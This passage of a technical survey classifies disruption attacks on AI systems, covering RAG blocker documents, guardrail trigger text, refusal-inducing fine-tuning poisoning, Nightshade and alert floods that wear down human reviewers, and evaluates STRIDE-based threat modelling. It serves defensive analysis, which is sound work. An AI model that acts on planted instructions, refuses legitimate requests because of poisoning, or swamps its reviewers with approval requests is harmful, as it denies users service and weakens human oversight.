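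The label affects the choice of defence here, as it did with OverThink. Shafran and colleagues describe RAG poisoning as a kind of indirect prompt injection, but their blockers contain no instructions. StruQ, a defence that trains a model to separate instructions from data, made their attack more successful in eight of nine tests. A related method, SecAlign, reduced the success rate from 25–60% to 5–20%. Each test had only 20 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a defender shouldn't assume that every protection against prompt injection will stop jamming.

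Filtering by perplexity looked more promising, because the blockers had an average perplexity of 291, compared with 16 for clean documents. Rephrasing each question before the search also reduced jamming to between 2% and 16%, but even without an attack, it stopped the system from answering 5% to 14% of questions.

Later attackers have evaded the perplexity filter. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) presents blocking documents that read naturally and give the model a plausible safety reason to refuse. Their perplexity overlaps with that of clean documents. The attack succeeded on 76.3%, 68.5% and 94.5% of questions from three standard datasets. Having the system double-check its refusals lowered the highest rate only to 93.8%, presumably because the check was given the same plausible reason.

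*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) classifies "soft failure" as an availability threat. In a soft failure, planted documents make the system give fluent answers that contain no useful information, so an operator who counts refusals would miss it.

*DenialRAG* (2026) also describes planting a single document, but to make the system give an answer the attacker has chosen. The paper explicitly excludes availability attacks from its scope. This attack enters the system the same way a blocker does, so its classification depends entirely on what the user receives.

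### Guardrails that block legitimate requests

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied attacks that make a guardrail block harmless requests. The attacker adds short text to a prompt template, the saved wording that a program attaches to everything a user sends. The guardrail then classifies the user's requests as unsafe, whatever they are about. Most research on guardrails concerns the opposite error, in which jailbreaks get harmful requests past them.

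An automated search produces this text. It starts with an openly harmful prompt that the guardrail reliably blocks, then shortens and garbles the prompt while checking that the guardrail still blocks it. The result can be about 30 characters long and meaningless to a human reader.

The table compares versions of the attack that put the text at the end of the request. An attacker with "full access" can inspect the guardrail's parameters, which is realistic for Llama Guard because Meta publishes them.

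| Target | What the attacker can use | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, first version | Full access | 96.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Full access | 98.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Queries only | 85.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | Queries only | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | Queries only | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | Text made for Llama Guard 3 | 0.7% |

Llama Guard 3 was no safer than the first version. When the text appeared at a random place in the request, the attack caused the first version to block 53.5% of requests and Llama Guard 3 to block 83.5%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers have paid too little attention to false positives. GPT-4o resisted the attack much better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning protects it, but this is doubtful because GPT-4o, unlike reasoning models, doesn't write out hidden reasoning before it answers.

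They also poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a task. After fine-tuning on 10 examples of refusing a harmless request, GPT-3.5 refused 57.4% of legitimate requests. With 20 examples and an ordinary, polite-sounding sentence as a trigger, it refused 77.8% of the requests that contained that sentence. The figures for GPT-4o were only 2.3% and 12.5%.

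The main weakness of the template attack is that the attacker must be able to edit files on the user's computer. Someone with that access could delete the program instead, although the user would notice at once. Zhang and colleagues point out that altering the template is stealthier. The altered template is also easy to repair once someone thinks to check it.

Making the guardrail more robust is harder. Zhang and colleagues tried two existing defences against the full-access attack, and the attack still got at least 40% of requests blocked. Even without an attack, the defended guardrails caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones.

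Guardrails also make mistakes when nobody attacks them, so a moderate rise in refusals may be hard to interpret. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that its new guardrail wrongly flags 4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Those prompts are deliberately tricky, such as one about a student who is afraid of "bombing" an exam, so the rate for everyday requests is probably lower. An operator would surely notice if refusals rose to 98%, but the 0.7% in the last row of the table could easily pass for normal errors.

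A guardrail that blocks a harmless request has misclassified it, which is a failure of integrity. Zhang and colleagues classify attacks that trigger such blocking as denial of service because the user can't get an answer. These attacks also fit the 2010 Berkeley definition of an availability attack, which refers to denial of service through false positives. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how many refusals guardrails actually cause, likewise calls the blocking of harmless inputs "a denial-of-service surface". It found that a guardrail that also checks images closes one gap in protection but refuses more harmless requests. Stricter settings may therefore make these attacks easier.

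### Nightshade, an attack that its makers call protection

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding et al., 2023) presents a poisoning attack designed for artists to use against companies that train image generators on their work without permission. When an artist runs the Nightshade program on a picture of a dog, it changes the pixels so that an image model processes the picture as something close to a cat. People still see a dog, and the caption still says "dog". A generator trained on enough of these pictures will produce cats when users ask for dogs.

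Nightshade works because even huge datasets contain relatively few examples of most concepts. In a dataset of 600 million captioned images, more than 92% of concepts each appeared in the captions of fewer than 240,000 images. The poisoned images have to outweigh only the images related to their target, and Nightshade needed about 100 per concept. Pictures with plainly wrong captions could also work, but the attack then took 500 to 1,000 pictures, and software that compares images with captions could find most of them.

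The damage spreads to related concepts, so users can't avoid it by rewording their requests. After Shan and colleagues poisoned "dog" in SD-XL, a version of the Stable Diffusion image generator, the model also failed on prompts for "puppy" and "husky". Unrelated concepts were mostly unaffected as long as the attack had only one target.

Poisoning many concepts degraded the whole model. Shan and colleagues measured image quality with a score called FID, for which lower is better. SD-XL scored 15.0 when clean and 39.6 after they had poisoned 250 concepts with 100 pictures each. For comparison, a generator from 2017 scored 35.5 and random noise scored 49.4. The attack used 25,000 poisoned pictures, and the researchers were updating an existing model with only 100,000 clean ones. If they added the poison to the clean pictures, it made up a fifth of the new data. Artists would struggle to reach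 that proportion in a dataset of hundreds of millions of pictures, although they could still spoil individual concepts.

The filters that Shan and colleagues tested didn't help much. One that removed images that were unusually hard for the model to learn caught 47% of the poisoned images and discarded 10% of the clean ones. That left 159 of 300 poisoned images per concept, still more than enough for the attack to work. But the researchers were testing their own attack against filters they chose, so a company with a strong reason to clean its data might do better.

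The Nightshade paper presents the tool as a way to protect copyright. Artists can ask companies not to collect their work, but companies don't have to comply, and artists can't reliably check whether they do. Poisoned images make it risky for companies to ignore the request. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in the first five days after its release.

A taxonomy sorted by method classifies Nightshade as data poisoning, regardless of who uses it or why. That seems right for a framework that helps people protect models, because a poisoned dataset does the same damage whether or not the artist had a good reason. The damage may also fall on a company that did nothing wrong, such as one that bought its images from a supplier who had ignored artists' requests not to use their work.

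Nightshade is harder to classify by goal. An artist who uses it to poison pictures presumably wants companies to leave them alone. Shan and colleagues note that even a filter that caught every poisoned picture would serve this purpose, because the company would then exclude those pictures from training. The same outcome would be a failure for a saboteur who wanted to ruin the model.

### False alarms that exhaust human reviewers

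Some attacks disrupt the people who check an AI system's output rather than the system's users. ATLAS's "chaff" entry, for example, covers floods of false alerts and approval requests. There is much less evidence for these attacks than for the others in this section. MITRE created the entry in 2021, and it still has the lowest grade.

Even a modest number of false alerts could do serious damage. Suppose a security team can check 500 alerts a day and normally receives 400. If an attacker adds 200 false alerts a day, the backlog grows by 100 a day and reaches 3,000 after 30 days. If the team checks alerts in order, a new alert about a real break-in will then wait six days.

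The team is unlikely to accept that delay and might instead make the detector less sensitive or close alerts after a quick glance. Reviewers who approve an agent's actions might begin to click "yes" automatically. These responses shorten the queue but increase the chance of missing something dangerous, which may be why the attacker planned the flood.

False alerts, like a guardrail's false positives, are failures of the detector's integrity. Excessive approval requests are different, because an agent that asks permission for every risky action is doing what its developers intended. Both leave reviewers short of time, which doesn't appear in a list of a system's software components.

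### Labelling the component and the service separately

Most of these conflicts arise because people are assessing the integrity or availability of different things. Zhang and colleagues consider whether a user can get an answer, while an analyst who examines the guardrail considers whether it classified the request correctly. Similarly, in the spam-filter example, the STRIDE label for the mail archive differed from the one for the mail service.

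The conflict mostly disappears if the analyst states the property violated twice, once for the component and once for the service:

- For the component that the attacker changed or fooled, a wrong output is a loss of integrity, and a late or missing output is a loss of availability.
- For the service, the analyst considers what its legitimate users receive. If they receive something false that they might act on, the service has lost integrity. If they receive nothing they can use, it has lost availability.

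Applied to the attacks in this section, along with the SpamBayes attack, the rule gives these results:

| Attack | Component | Property the component loses | Property the service loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish backdoor | Language model | Integrity | Availability, for requests with the trigger |
| Backdoor for harmful requests | Language model | Integrity | Integrity |
| Blocker document | Language model in a RAG system | Integrity | Availability, for one question |
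| Soft failure | Language model in a RAG system | Integrity | Availability, perhaps unnoticed |
| DenialRAG | Language model in a RAG system | Integrity | Integrity |
| Text that sets off a guardrail | Guardrail | Integrity | Availability, for users of the altered template |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | Language model | Integrity | Availability |
| Nightshade, one concept | Image generator | Integrity | Availability, for that concept and related ones |
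| Nightshade, 250 concepts | Image generator | Integrity | Availability, for nearly all requests |
| False alerts | Detector | Integrity | Availability of human review |
| Excessive approval requests | Agent | None | Availability of human review |
| SpamBayes dictionary attack | Spam filter | Integrity | Availability of legitimate mail |

In most rows, the component loses integrity and the service loses availability. Researchers and frameworks often label these attacks differently because each label is correct for one of the two columns. This also explains some confusing names, such as MITRE's *Erode AI Model Integrity*, which is named for what happens to the model but has a description that is mostly about the service.

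The rule is most useful for attacks that use the same method but have different effects, because a single label would hide either the shared method or the different effects. A blocker document and a DenialRAG document enter the database in the same way, so the same checks on new documents might catch both. An operator could look for the blocker's effects by counting refusals, but this would not detect DenialRAG because the system still answers confidently. The two backdoors planted by Souly and colleagues also share a method but have different effects.

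### Where the rule fails

The distinction between receiving false information and receiving none is weakest for refusals. Suppose a manager asks a RAG system whether any customers have complained about an employee, and a blocker document makes it reply that it has no information. The manager can't use the answer, so availability is lost. But the manager may well conclude, falsely, that nobody has complained. Shafran and colleagues consider refusals attractive to attackers partly because nobody can fact-check them. Both the availability and integrity labels apply here, and the right choice depends on how the manager interprets the reply.

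The rule also doesn't specify how much of a service has to fail. A blocker document stops a system from answering one question out of millions, which hardly matters to the operator of a general search tool. But the same document disables a tool built to answer that question, such as one that checks contracts for one forbidden clause. The table therefore has to list which requests the attack affects, and someone still has to decide whether they are important enough to count as a loss of service.

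The label for the service can also depend on a setting that the attacker doesn't control. In an experiment in *From Shield to Target* (2026), a guardrail that ran out of time blocked 34 of an agent's 55 actions because its default was to block. With the opposite default, the service would have stayed available but lost a safeguard. An operator knows the setting and can fill in the table, but the editors of a public catalogue write for all operators, so they would need a separate entry for each default.

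Analysts may also disagree about where a component ends and a service begins. A company that sells a guardrail to other businesses regards the guardrail as its service and would record the false positives as a loss of integrity. Its customers would record them as a loss of availability. The two records are compatible only if both name the service they describe.

Neither column covers cost. OverThink can quadruple the operator's bill, but by the rule's tests it may harm neither the component nor the service, because the answer is usually still correct. An analyst who wants to cover every form of disruption would have to add a third column for cost. Motive would also need its own column, since the Nightshade rows don't distinguish an artist from a saboteur.

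## How well does STRIDE-style threat modelling find disruption threats to AI systems?

Analysts using STRIDE examine the parts of a system one at a time, so the mismatch between a component's label and the service's label comes up constantly. The method also depends on analysts noticing the threats. In an early study of overlooked threats, student analysts missed about two-thirds of the threats to an ordinary software system, and they missed more denial-of-service threats than any other kind. There is much less evidence on AI systems, and most of it comes from researchers testing their own methods.

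### The six categories and the procedure

The table below pairs each STRIDE category with the property it violates, following Beyer (2026), in *TRACE*. The examples concern an imaginary shop's chatbot.

| Category | Property violated | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger logs in as a customer |
| Tampering | Integrity | An intruder rewrites the refund policy in the chatbot's database |
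| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A customer denies cancelling an order, and no log proves otherwise |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | The chatbot reveals another customer's address |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of long questions stops the chatbot from answering |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A customer gets the chatbot to issue a refund that only staff may approve |

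Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015), in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, break the procedure into four steps:

1. The analysts diagram the system in the way described earlier, which produces a data-flow diagram, and write down their assumptions, for example that an attacker can read the network traffic.
2. They look up which of the six categories apply to each type of element in the diagram.
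3. For each element and category, they work through a checklist of specific threats and discard those that their assumptions rule out.
4. They document the remaining threats, including how each attack would happen and how to prevent it.

The second step uses a fixed table:

| Element | S | T | R | I | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside party | Yes | | Yes | | | |
| Data flow | | Yes | | Yes | Yes | |
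| Data store | | Yes | | Yes | Yes | |
| Process | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Teams can rule out disruption threats by assumption, without examining them. One team in the study by Scandariato and colleagues assumed that the system had unlimited storage, which left it fewer denial-of-service threats to consider. A team that assumed its cloud provider would always supply more computing power might also dismiss flooding attacks, although the company would still have to pay for the extra machines.

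### Why disruption falls under two letters

Tampering and denial of service apply to the same elements, so an analyst has to consider both for every process, data store and data flow. Scandariato and colleagues define tampering as illegitimately modifying a resource and denial of service as making a resource unavailable to its intended users. Since the first is an action and the second is a result, one attack can easily be both.

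Poisoning a spam filter, as in the earlier example, is both tampering and denial of service, while a flood of requests is only denial of service because nobody has modified anything. If analysts write down only the first label they think of, they will probably choose tampering whenever they examine the archive before the filter. A manager who later counts the threats under denial of service will then underestimate the number of ways to disrupt the service.

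Attacks through a model's input can also be hard to find with STRIDE, because the attacker may be allowed to supply that input. For example, a customer can email a company a document containing planted instructions without breaking into anything. Beyer criticises STRIDE because its properties don't indicate who is acting or whether the action was authorised. He works for a security firm and is promoting an alternative method, but the criticism is fair here, because an analyst looking for illegitimate changes to a database could overlook a harmful document that arrived in the normal way.

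### What the AI versions change

At least two methods are called STRIDE-AI. Lara Mauri and Ernesto Damiani published the older one in 2021. It adds AI-specific assets to the diagram, such as training data and models, and covers data collection, training and deployment. According to *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the analyst considers how each type of asset could fail and derives threats from the properties that the failure would violate.

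This should help with disruption that starts in training. The spam filter's archive would be on the list of assets from the beginning, and an analyst would have to consider what happens if it contains bad examples. But the evidence that the method works is limited. Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024) point out in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* that the method was evaluated on a single case, without users. They also note that analysts have to match threats to assets by hand.

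*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) presents the newer method of that name, which keeps the six letters but gives each a meaning specific to AI. Tampering becomes data or model poisoning, and denial of service becomes resource exhaustion, illustrated by sponge examples. The new meaning of D makes it easy to remember that attackers can waste a model's computing power, but it also narrows the category, because an attack that makes a model refuse every question may not exhaust any resources.

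Their risk scores could also lead a team to neglect some disruption attacks. The score is likelihood multiplied by impact, each rated from 1 to 5, and a score of 5 or less counts as low risk. Attacks that need significant resources and have no public tools, such as poisoning a model's parameters, get a likelihood of 1, so they are always rated low risk, even if they would ruin the model.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested the method on one chatbot in an isolated test environment. They tried 50 malicious prompts three times each, then added defences and tried again. The attacks' success rate fell from 80% to 15%. The experiment provides no evidence about disruption, because all five types of prompt were attempts to make the chatbot break its rules, and none aimed to slow it down, raise its costs or stop it from answering. The published rates also seem approximate, since each type had 10 prompts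 and 30 attempts, and no whole number of successes gives the reported 85%.

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) extends STRIDE to AI agents. It keeps the six original categories and adds an A for attacks specific to agents, including prompt injection and unsafe use of tools. The new category is defined mostly by the method of attack, while the original six are defined by the property violated, so one attack can fit both. A web page whose planted instructions send an agent into an expensive loop would fit A because of the instructions and D (denial of service) because of the result.

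ASTRIDE also automates the analysis. Several image-reading models examine a diagram of the system, and a reasoning model combines their findings into one list of threats. Bandara and colleagues trained and tested the image-reading models on about 1,200 synthetic diagrams. They report that ASTRIDE is accurate but give no accuracy figure, only training curves and examples from before and after training. In one example, a model found only prompt injection before training, but also found poisoned context and unsafe tool use afterwards. All the threats the paper describes in these examples belong to the new category, so it is unclear how well ASTRIDE finds denial of service. The training curves also show signs of overfitting, so the models may do worse on diagrams unlike those they trained on.

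### ThreatFinderAI and the choice of a goal

ThreatFinderAI, a tool by von der Assen and colleagues, uses existing threat catalogues instead of new categories. The user draws a diagram of a system using 72 symbols for AI-related components, and the tool looks up threats to those components in three sources, including ATLAS. It can therefore suggest disruption attacks that the user has never heard of.

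Von der Assen and colleagues tested the tool on a healthcare data platform. Four experts first built a threat model by hand and found 44 threats. Seven other people, none with a background in security, then analysed the same platform with the tool. Four of the seven, including a pharmacist who knew little about AI, found all the relevant threats.

This result is encouraging, but the test was easier than a real analysis because the tool's catalogue of 96 threats included all 44 on the experts' list, so participants only had to recognise them. Von der Assen and colleagues don't report how many irrelevant threats participants selected, although they acknowledge that users still have to discard some. They also don't give separate results for availability, and the platform's owners cared mostly about confidentiality.

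The second test of ThreatFinderAI shows how an analysis can exclude disruption threats at the first step. A law firm wanted to use a language model to draft objection letters. Users of the tool choose a main security goal, and the firm chose confidentiality because its staff could still write letters by hand if the system failed. The tool found ten assets in the diagram but displayed only the four relevant to that goal. After further filtering, three threats remained, all involving data leaks.

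The firm's choice was reasonable, but being able to work without the system only limits the harm from an outage. It doesn't protect the firm from a huge bill or from plausible letters that take longer to correct than to write. A team could reduce this problem by repeating the search with availability as the goal, which would probably take much less time than drawing the diagram.

### Three methods on one email system

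Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues provide a more independent test. They searched the research literature in June 2025, narrowed 337 studies to eight, and chose three methods to try on a real company's system:

- The AI-as-a-Service (AIaaS) framework gives STRIDE-based lists of threats for data, models, environments and processes.
- ADMIn sorts attacks by whether they target a dataset, a model or an input.
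- ThreatFinderAI was the only one of the three with its own software.

The system reads emails and PDF attachments from a company's customers and produces market reports for them. Its diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties. Under the STRIDE table above, there would be 166 combinations of element and category to check (60 for the processes, 21 for the stores, 81 for the flows and 4 for the outside parties). Denial of service and tampering would account for 44 each.

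The researchers limited their analysis to the parts that use language models. They describe three of the ten processes as assisted by language models but analyse four: PDF processing, validated email processing, customer record preparation and report generation. They don't explain the difference.

To compare the methods, they matched each one's findings to OWASP's 2025 list. The table shows which of the four processes each method flagged. It leaves out findings that concern only data flows, and one OWASP category that didn't apply to the system.

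| OWASP category | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | None | All four | All four |
| Sensitive information disclosure | All four | None (data flows only) | All four |
| Data and model poisoning | All four | All four | None (data flows only) |
| Unbounded consumption | PDFs, reports | PDFs, reports | PDFs, reports |
| Supply chain | None | None | None |
| Excessive agency | None | None | None |
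| Improper output handling, system prompt leakage, misinformation | None | None | None |

All three methods identified PDF processing and report generation as targets for denial of service, but none flagged the processing of validated emails. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues say the first two are targets because they involve resource-intensive model operations and input that outsiders control. Both reasons seem to apply to the emails too, since customers write them and a language model reads them. Perhaps emails are usually short enough to process without using many resources, but the study doesn't explain the omission.

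The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same researchers applied all three methods, so a single judgement could have affected all three results. They also matched the findings to OWASP's list themselves and left out those that didn't clearly match a category.

Measuring the methods against OWASP's categories also limits what the study can show about disruption. Denial of service could count only as Unbounded Consumption, which covers excessive resource use. The table would have had no obvious place for a method's warning that someone could cut the data flow between two processes or make a model's answers useless.

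Two of the gaps could lead to disruption. "Excessive agency" means that a system has more power to act than it needs, which could let an attacker make an agent delete a company's files. The supply chain is a concern because the company gets its language model from an outside provider, Azure OpenAI, and a fault or compromise there could affect every process that uses the model. None of the three methods led the researchers to consider the supply chain.

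Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues then surveyed seven members of the company's development team, who rated ThreatFinderAI highest in all seven areas. The developers consistently named prompt injection, data poisoning and disclosure of sensitive information as the most valuable threats, not denial of service. One called poisoning "silent and sneaky". But the developers had only read a report on the results and had not used the methods, so their answers show which findings interested them but not how well a typical development team would do on its own. The researchers also acknowledge that the study covers only one system.

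### A document that makes the checker reject everything

The same system is a good test of the labels. One of its tasks is to validate incoming emails, for example by checking for duplicates. Suppose an attacker sends a PDF with a hidden line telling the model to treat all later messages as duplicates, and the system includes the text of earlier messages whenever it checks a new one. The model then reads the planted line each time and rejects every customer's email.

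This attack is hypothetical, and the labels below are inferences from each method's categories:

| Method | Likely label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE, applied to the stored messages | Tampering | The planted text corrupts what the checker relies on |
| STRIDE, applied to the checker | Denial of service | Customers' requests no longer get through |
| AIaaS | Evasion or tampering | The method has no category for prompt injection |
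| ADMIn, ThreatFinderAI | Prompt injection | The document contains instructions |
| STRIDE-AI (2026) | Elevation of privilege | Its authors classify indirect prompt injection as "alignment bypass", their version of this category |
| ASTRIDE | Agent-specific attack | Prompt injection belongs to the new category |

One document could therefore get four different letters (T, D, E and A), depending on the method and on which part of the system the analyst examined. Under the rule from the previous section, the checker loses integrity and the service loses availability.

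A team would choose different defences depending on the label. Of the study's four processes, the processing of validated emails is the closest to this checker, and no method flagged it for denial of service. A team that used only the denial-of-service findings would probably limit PDF size and computing per report. Neither limit would stop this attack, because the PDF is short and the rejected emails never reach the report generator, which would lower the company's computing bill.

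A team that followed the prompt-injection findings would at least examine the right process. It might separate the text of emails from the model's instructions, which could prevent the attack. But it would also need to know how to recognize a successful attack. If the checker normally rejects 5 emails out of 100 and suddenly rejects all of them, an alarm on the rejection rate would reveal the problem within hours, whatever the cause. Analysts are more likely to think of that alarm if they have written down the attack's effect on customers as well as its method.

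### How many threats do analysts miss?

Even perfect categories don't help with threats that analysts overlook. Scandariato and colleagues measured how often analysts overlook threats by asking 57 master's students to apply STRIDE to a digital publishing system for newspapers. The students worked in teams of three to five over three successive years of a course. Two of the researchers decided which threats in STRIDE's checklists applied to the system and compared each team's report with their list.

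In the first two years, the ten teams missed 64% of the threats on average. In the third year, when the system had some security features and the diagrams were much larger, four teams missed 69%. Most of the threats the teams reported were correct (81% in the first two years and 76% in the third).

The student teams found only slightly more than a quarter of the denial-of-service threats and missed more in this category than in any other. Scandariato and colleagues looked for particular threats that teams kept forgetting but found none. They suspect that the number of possibilities overwhelmed the students, since the denial-of-service checklist had as many as 20 specific threats, compared with 16 for information disclosure.

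Results varied widely between teams. The best team correctly identified 53 threats and missed 2, while the worst identified 8 and missed 52. The best team raised the average considerably, and the median team found only about 26% of the threats. Spending longer on the task didn't reliably help, and the students seemed unaware of how much they had missed. A manager who receives a list of 15 threats can't easily tell whether the list is nearly complete or includes only a quarter of what it should.

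These figures could overstate or understate the problem for AI systems. The participants were students, and experienced analysts might do better. But a threat counted as missed only if it was already in STRIDE's checklists. A team analysing a chatbot could score 100% by working through every item in those checklists, without ever considering prompt injection or a decoy puzzle that wastes reasoning.

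Later experiments measured how many of the reported threats were correct, but they don't give a newer figure for missed denial-of-service threats. *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018) tested two versions of STRIDE, one in which analysts consider each component separately and one in which they consider pairs of interacting components. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated the experiment with a home monitoring system.

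| Experiment | Participants | Correct, component by component | Correct, pair by pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuma and Scandariato | 110 students | 62% | 58% |
| Mbaka and Tuma | 45 students | 40% | 43% |

Neither experiment found a significant difference between the two versions in this respect. The lower scores in the replication don't necessarily mean that its students were worse at spotting threats. They worked in pairs instead of larger teams and had about half as much time. Markers also counted a threat as wrong if it lacked a proper description or a stated assumption. One pair listed 70 threats, of which 7 were marked correct.

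Mbaka and Tuma counted a threat as an error if students named the right component but chose the wrong STRIDE category. A student who labelled a poisoned archive "denial of service" could therefore lose a mark that another earned by writing "tampering", although both had noticed the same danger. Many attacks on AI systems fit both categories, so a score based on this rule would partly measure whether analysts share the examiner's preferences.

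### Do analysts agree with each other?

The most direct test of a set of categories would be to give several analysts the same attacks and see how often they chose the same labels. None of these studies did this for disruption attacks on AI. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that different assessors might give different risk scores and plan to test this.

Scandariato and colleagues report that the two researchers who marked the students' work disagreed on fewer than 4% of 260 reported threats. This is a narrow kind of agreement, because the researchers were judging whether threats were correct and had already agreed on a list of those that applied to the system. Two analysts at different companies would not share such a list.

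Research in the car industry comes closer to normal working conditions. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a version in which analysts consider risk from the start instead of at the end. An extended study by Tuma and colleagues involved 15 people at two automotive organisations, each of which had two teams analyse the same system with different techniques.

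Tuma and colleagues found that teams using the two techniques identified threats at the same rate, but the eSTRIDE teams identified twice as many high-priority ones. Two threat models of the same length can therefore differ greatly in usefulness. Security experience had only a small effect on the quality of the results. However, the comparison doesn't isolate disagreement between analysts, because the teams differed in both their members and their technique.

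### A published threat model with doubtful labels

Labelling mistakes also occur outside experiments. OpenClaw, a software project for running AI agents, publishes a threat model that uses ATLAS identifiers. The three threats on its *Impact (AML.TA0011)* page all have the same technique, Erode AI Model Integrity (T0031).

| Threat in OpenClaw's model | OpenClaw's label | Closer ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|
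| An attacker runs commands on the user's computer | Erode AI Model Integrity | Machine Compromise |
| An attacker uses up paid credits or computing power | Erode AI Model Integrity | Cost Harvesting or Denial of AI Service |
| An attacker makes the agent send offensive messages | Erode AI Model Integrity | External Harms |

The first label is the hardest to defend, because an attacker who runs commands on someone's computer may leave the model's performance unchanged and would probably want the user to keep trusting it. Machine Compromise fits much better, but it is a newer entry and may not have existed when OpenClaw's developers chose the label.

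That excuse is less convincing for the second threat. Denial of AI Service and Cost Harvesting both have lower identifiers than the chaff-data entry, which MITRE created in 2021, so they were probably available. OpenClaw lists no current defences against this threat and rates the remaining risk as high because the software doesn't limit how many messages each sender can submit. Because of the label, someone using ATLAS identifiers to search a collection of threat models for attacks on cost or availability would miss this threat.

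The descriptions are much better than the labels. For the second threat, OpenClaw lists floods of automated messages and expensive tool calls as attack methods, and recommends per-sender limits and cost budgets. A developer who read the entry and ignored the identifier would know what to fix, but the entry would count as an error under a marking rule like Mbaka and Tuma's.

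## What can a taxonomy not tell a defender about disruption?

Better ATLAS labels would have made OpenClaw's threat model easier for other people to search, but the developers would still have had to work out who might attack, how likely each attack was, how much harm it would do and how to prevent it. Taxonomies offer limited help with these questions, and engineers have developed other methods to answer some of them.

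### An attacker's goal is usually a guess

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, analyse an online shop whose model scores customers' reviews and displays the best ones first. The attacker they consider can post reviews by posing as an ordinary buyer. Three of the attacks they describe begin in much the same way, with the attacker posting many different reviews and watching what happens:

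| What the attacker watches | What the attacker wants | Property violated |
|---|---|---|
| Where each review appears in the list | Misleading reviews at the top | Integrity |
| Where each review appears in the list | A copy of the model | Confidentiality |
| How long each review takes to appear | Reviews that slow the system down | Availability |

The shop's staff see only a stream of reviews and can't tell from it which attack is under way. Larger floods are just as ambiguous, because the attacker may want to collect a ransom, hurt a competitor, or distract the security team while somebody else steals data.

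A disruption may also have no attacker behind it. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) models a hospital assistant built on a language model. One of the threats it lists is "task mismanagement", in which the assistant sends tasks to the wrong tool or in the wrong order. The paper gives both bugs and deliberate manipulation as possible causes. Similarly, an agent stuck in a loop could run up the same bill whether a faulty update or an attacker caused the loop.

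Analysts can record an attack's method and effect first, and add the goal if evidence of it turns up later. That is enough for the first response, but not for the investigation that follows. If a flooding attack might be cover for theft, somebody has to check what data left the network during it. The safest policy is probably to check after every serious flood, since the team won't know in advance which ones were a distraction.

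### Catalogues have gaps, and lists of the gaps go out of date

Kiribuchi and colleagues compared their guide with ATLAS in 2025 and found five attacks missing from ATLAS. Three of them are attacks on privacy: attribute inference, property inference and prompt stealing. The others are adversarial fine-tuning, in which someone gives a finished model harmful extra training, and Rowhammer.

Rowhammer is the most relevant to disruption. An attacker repeatedly reads the same rows of a memory chip until electrical interference changes bits in neighbouring rows. If those bits hold a model's parameters, the model may start to give wrong answers even though the file it was loaded from is unchanged. The attacker generally has to run a program on the same machine, so this is mainly a concern where several customers share hardware. The NIST taxonomy might not help either, because Kiribuchi and colleagues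 match Rowhammer to NIST's entry for model extraction, a kind of theft, so an operator who read only the entries under availability would miss it.

A list of gaps from 2025 doesn't reliably describe the current ATLAS, however. In the guide's table, T0018.001 is the identifier for injecting a malicious payload into a model, but in the July 2026 release of ATLAS it is the identifier for Modify AI Model Architecture. MITRE has also added dozens of techniques in the meantime, so some of the five attacks may now have entries. None of the nine techniques under Impact in that release is specific to memory faults, but there could be an entry under another tactic.

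The guide also has gaps. It matches energy-latency attacks to Cost Harvesting and Craft Adversarial Data, but its table of ATLAS equivalents omits Denial of AI Service and the entry for chaff data. A hospital that replaced ATLAS with the guide would therefore gain an entry for Rowhammer but lose the one for ordinary floods of requests.

Using two catalogues together would help, though the defender would have to sort out the duplicates. Broad categories would also help, because they can include attacks that nobody has invented yet. STRIDE's denial of service category would cover a new attack of this kind, while a catalogue of techniques would need a new entry. But an analyst who has never heard of Rowhammer is unlikely to think of it just because a suitable category exists.

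### A category has no likelihood or severity

The label Denial of AI Service applies to both a two-second delay in a shop's chatbot and an outage in an emergency ward. ATLAS's grades and OWASP's ranks add some information, but not about any particular system. In *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) complain that engineers have no standard way to decide whether, for example, a chatbot's false statements are more dangerous than a recommendation system's gradual loss of accuracy. They contrast this with conventional security, where the standard Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is used to rate software flaws from 0 to 10.

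FRAME is an attempt to provide such scores for attacks on machine learning. Shapira and colleagues designed it for people who know their own system well but aren't experts on these attacks. It has five steps:

1. The system's owner answers a questionnaire about the system, one type of attacker and the harm that different attacks would do. FRAME converts the answers on security and harm into numbers from 0 to 1.
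2. For each attack, FRAME multiplies the numbers for all the conditions that affect how feasible it is. It then puts the results on a logarithmic scale and adjusts them so that the least feasible attack gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1.
3. It estimates the attack's success rate from a database of published experiments. If no experiment matches the system exactly, it uses less similar ones and gives them less weight.
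4. It multiplies feasibility by success rate to get a likelihood. It does this separately for digital and physical versions of the attack, then combines the two.
5. It multiplies the likelihood by the impact and by 10, with a maximum score of 10.

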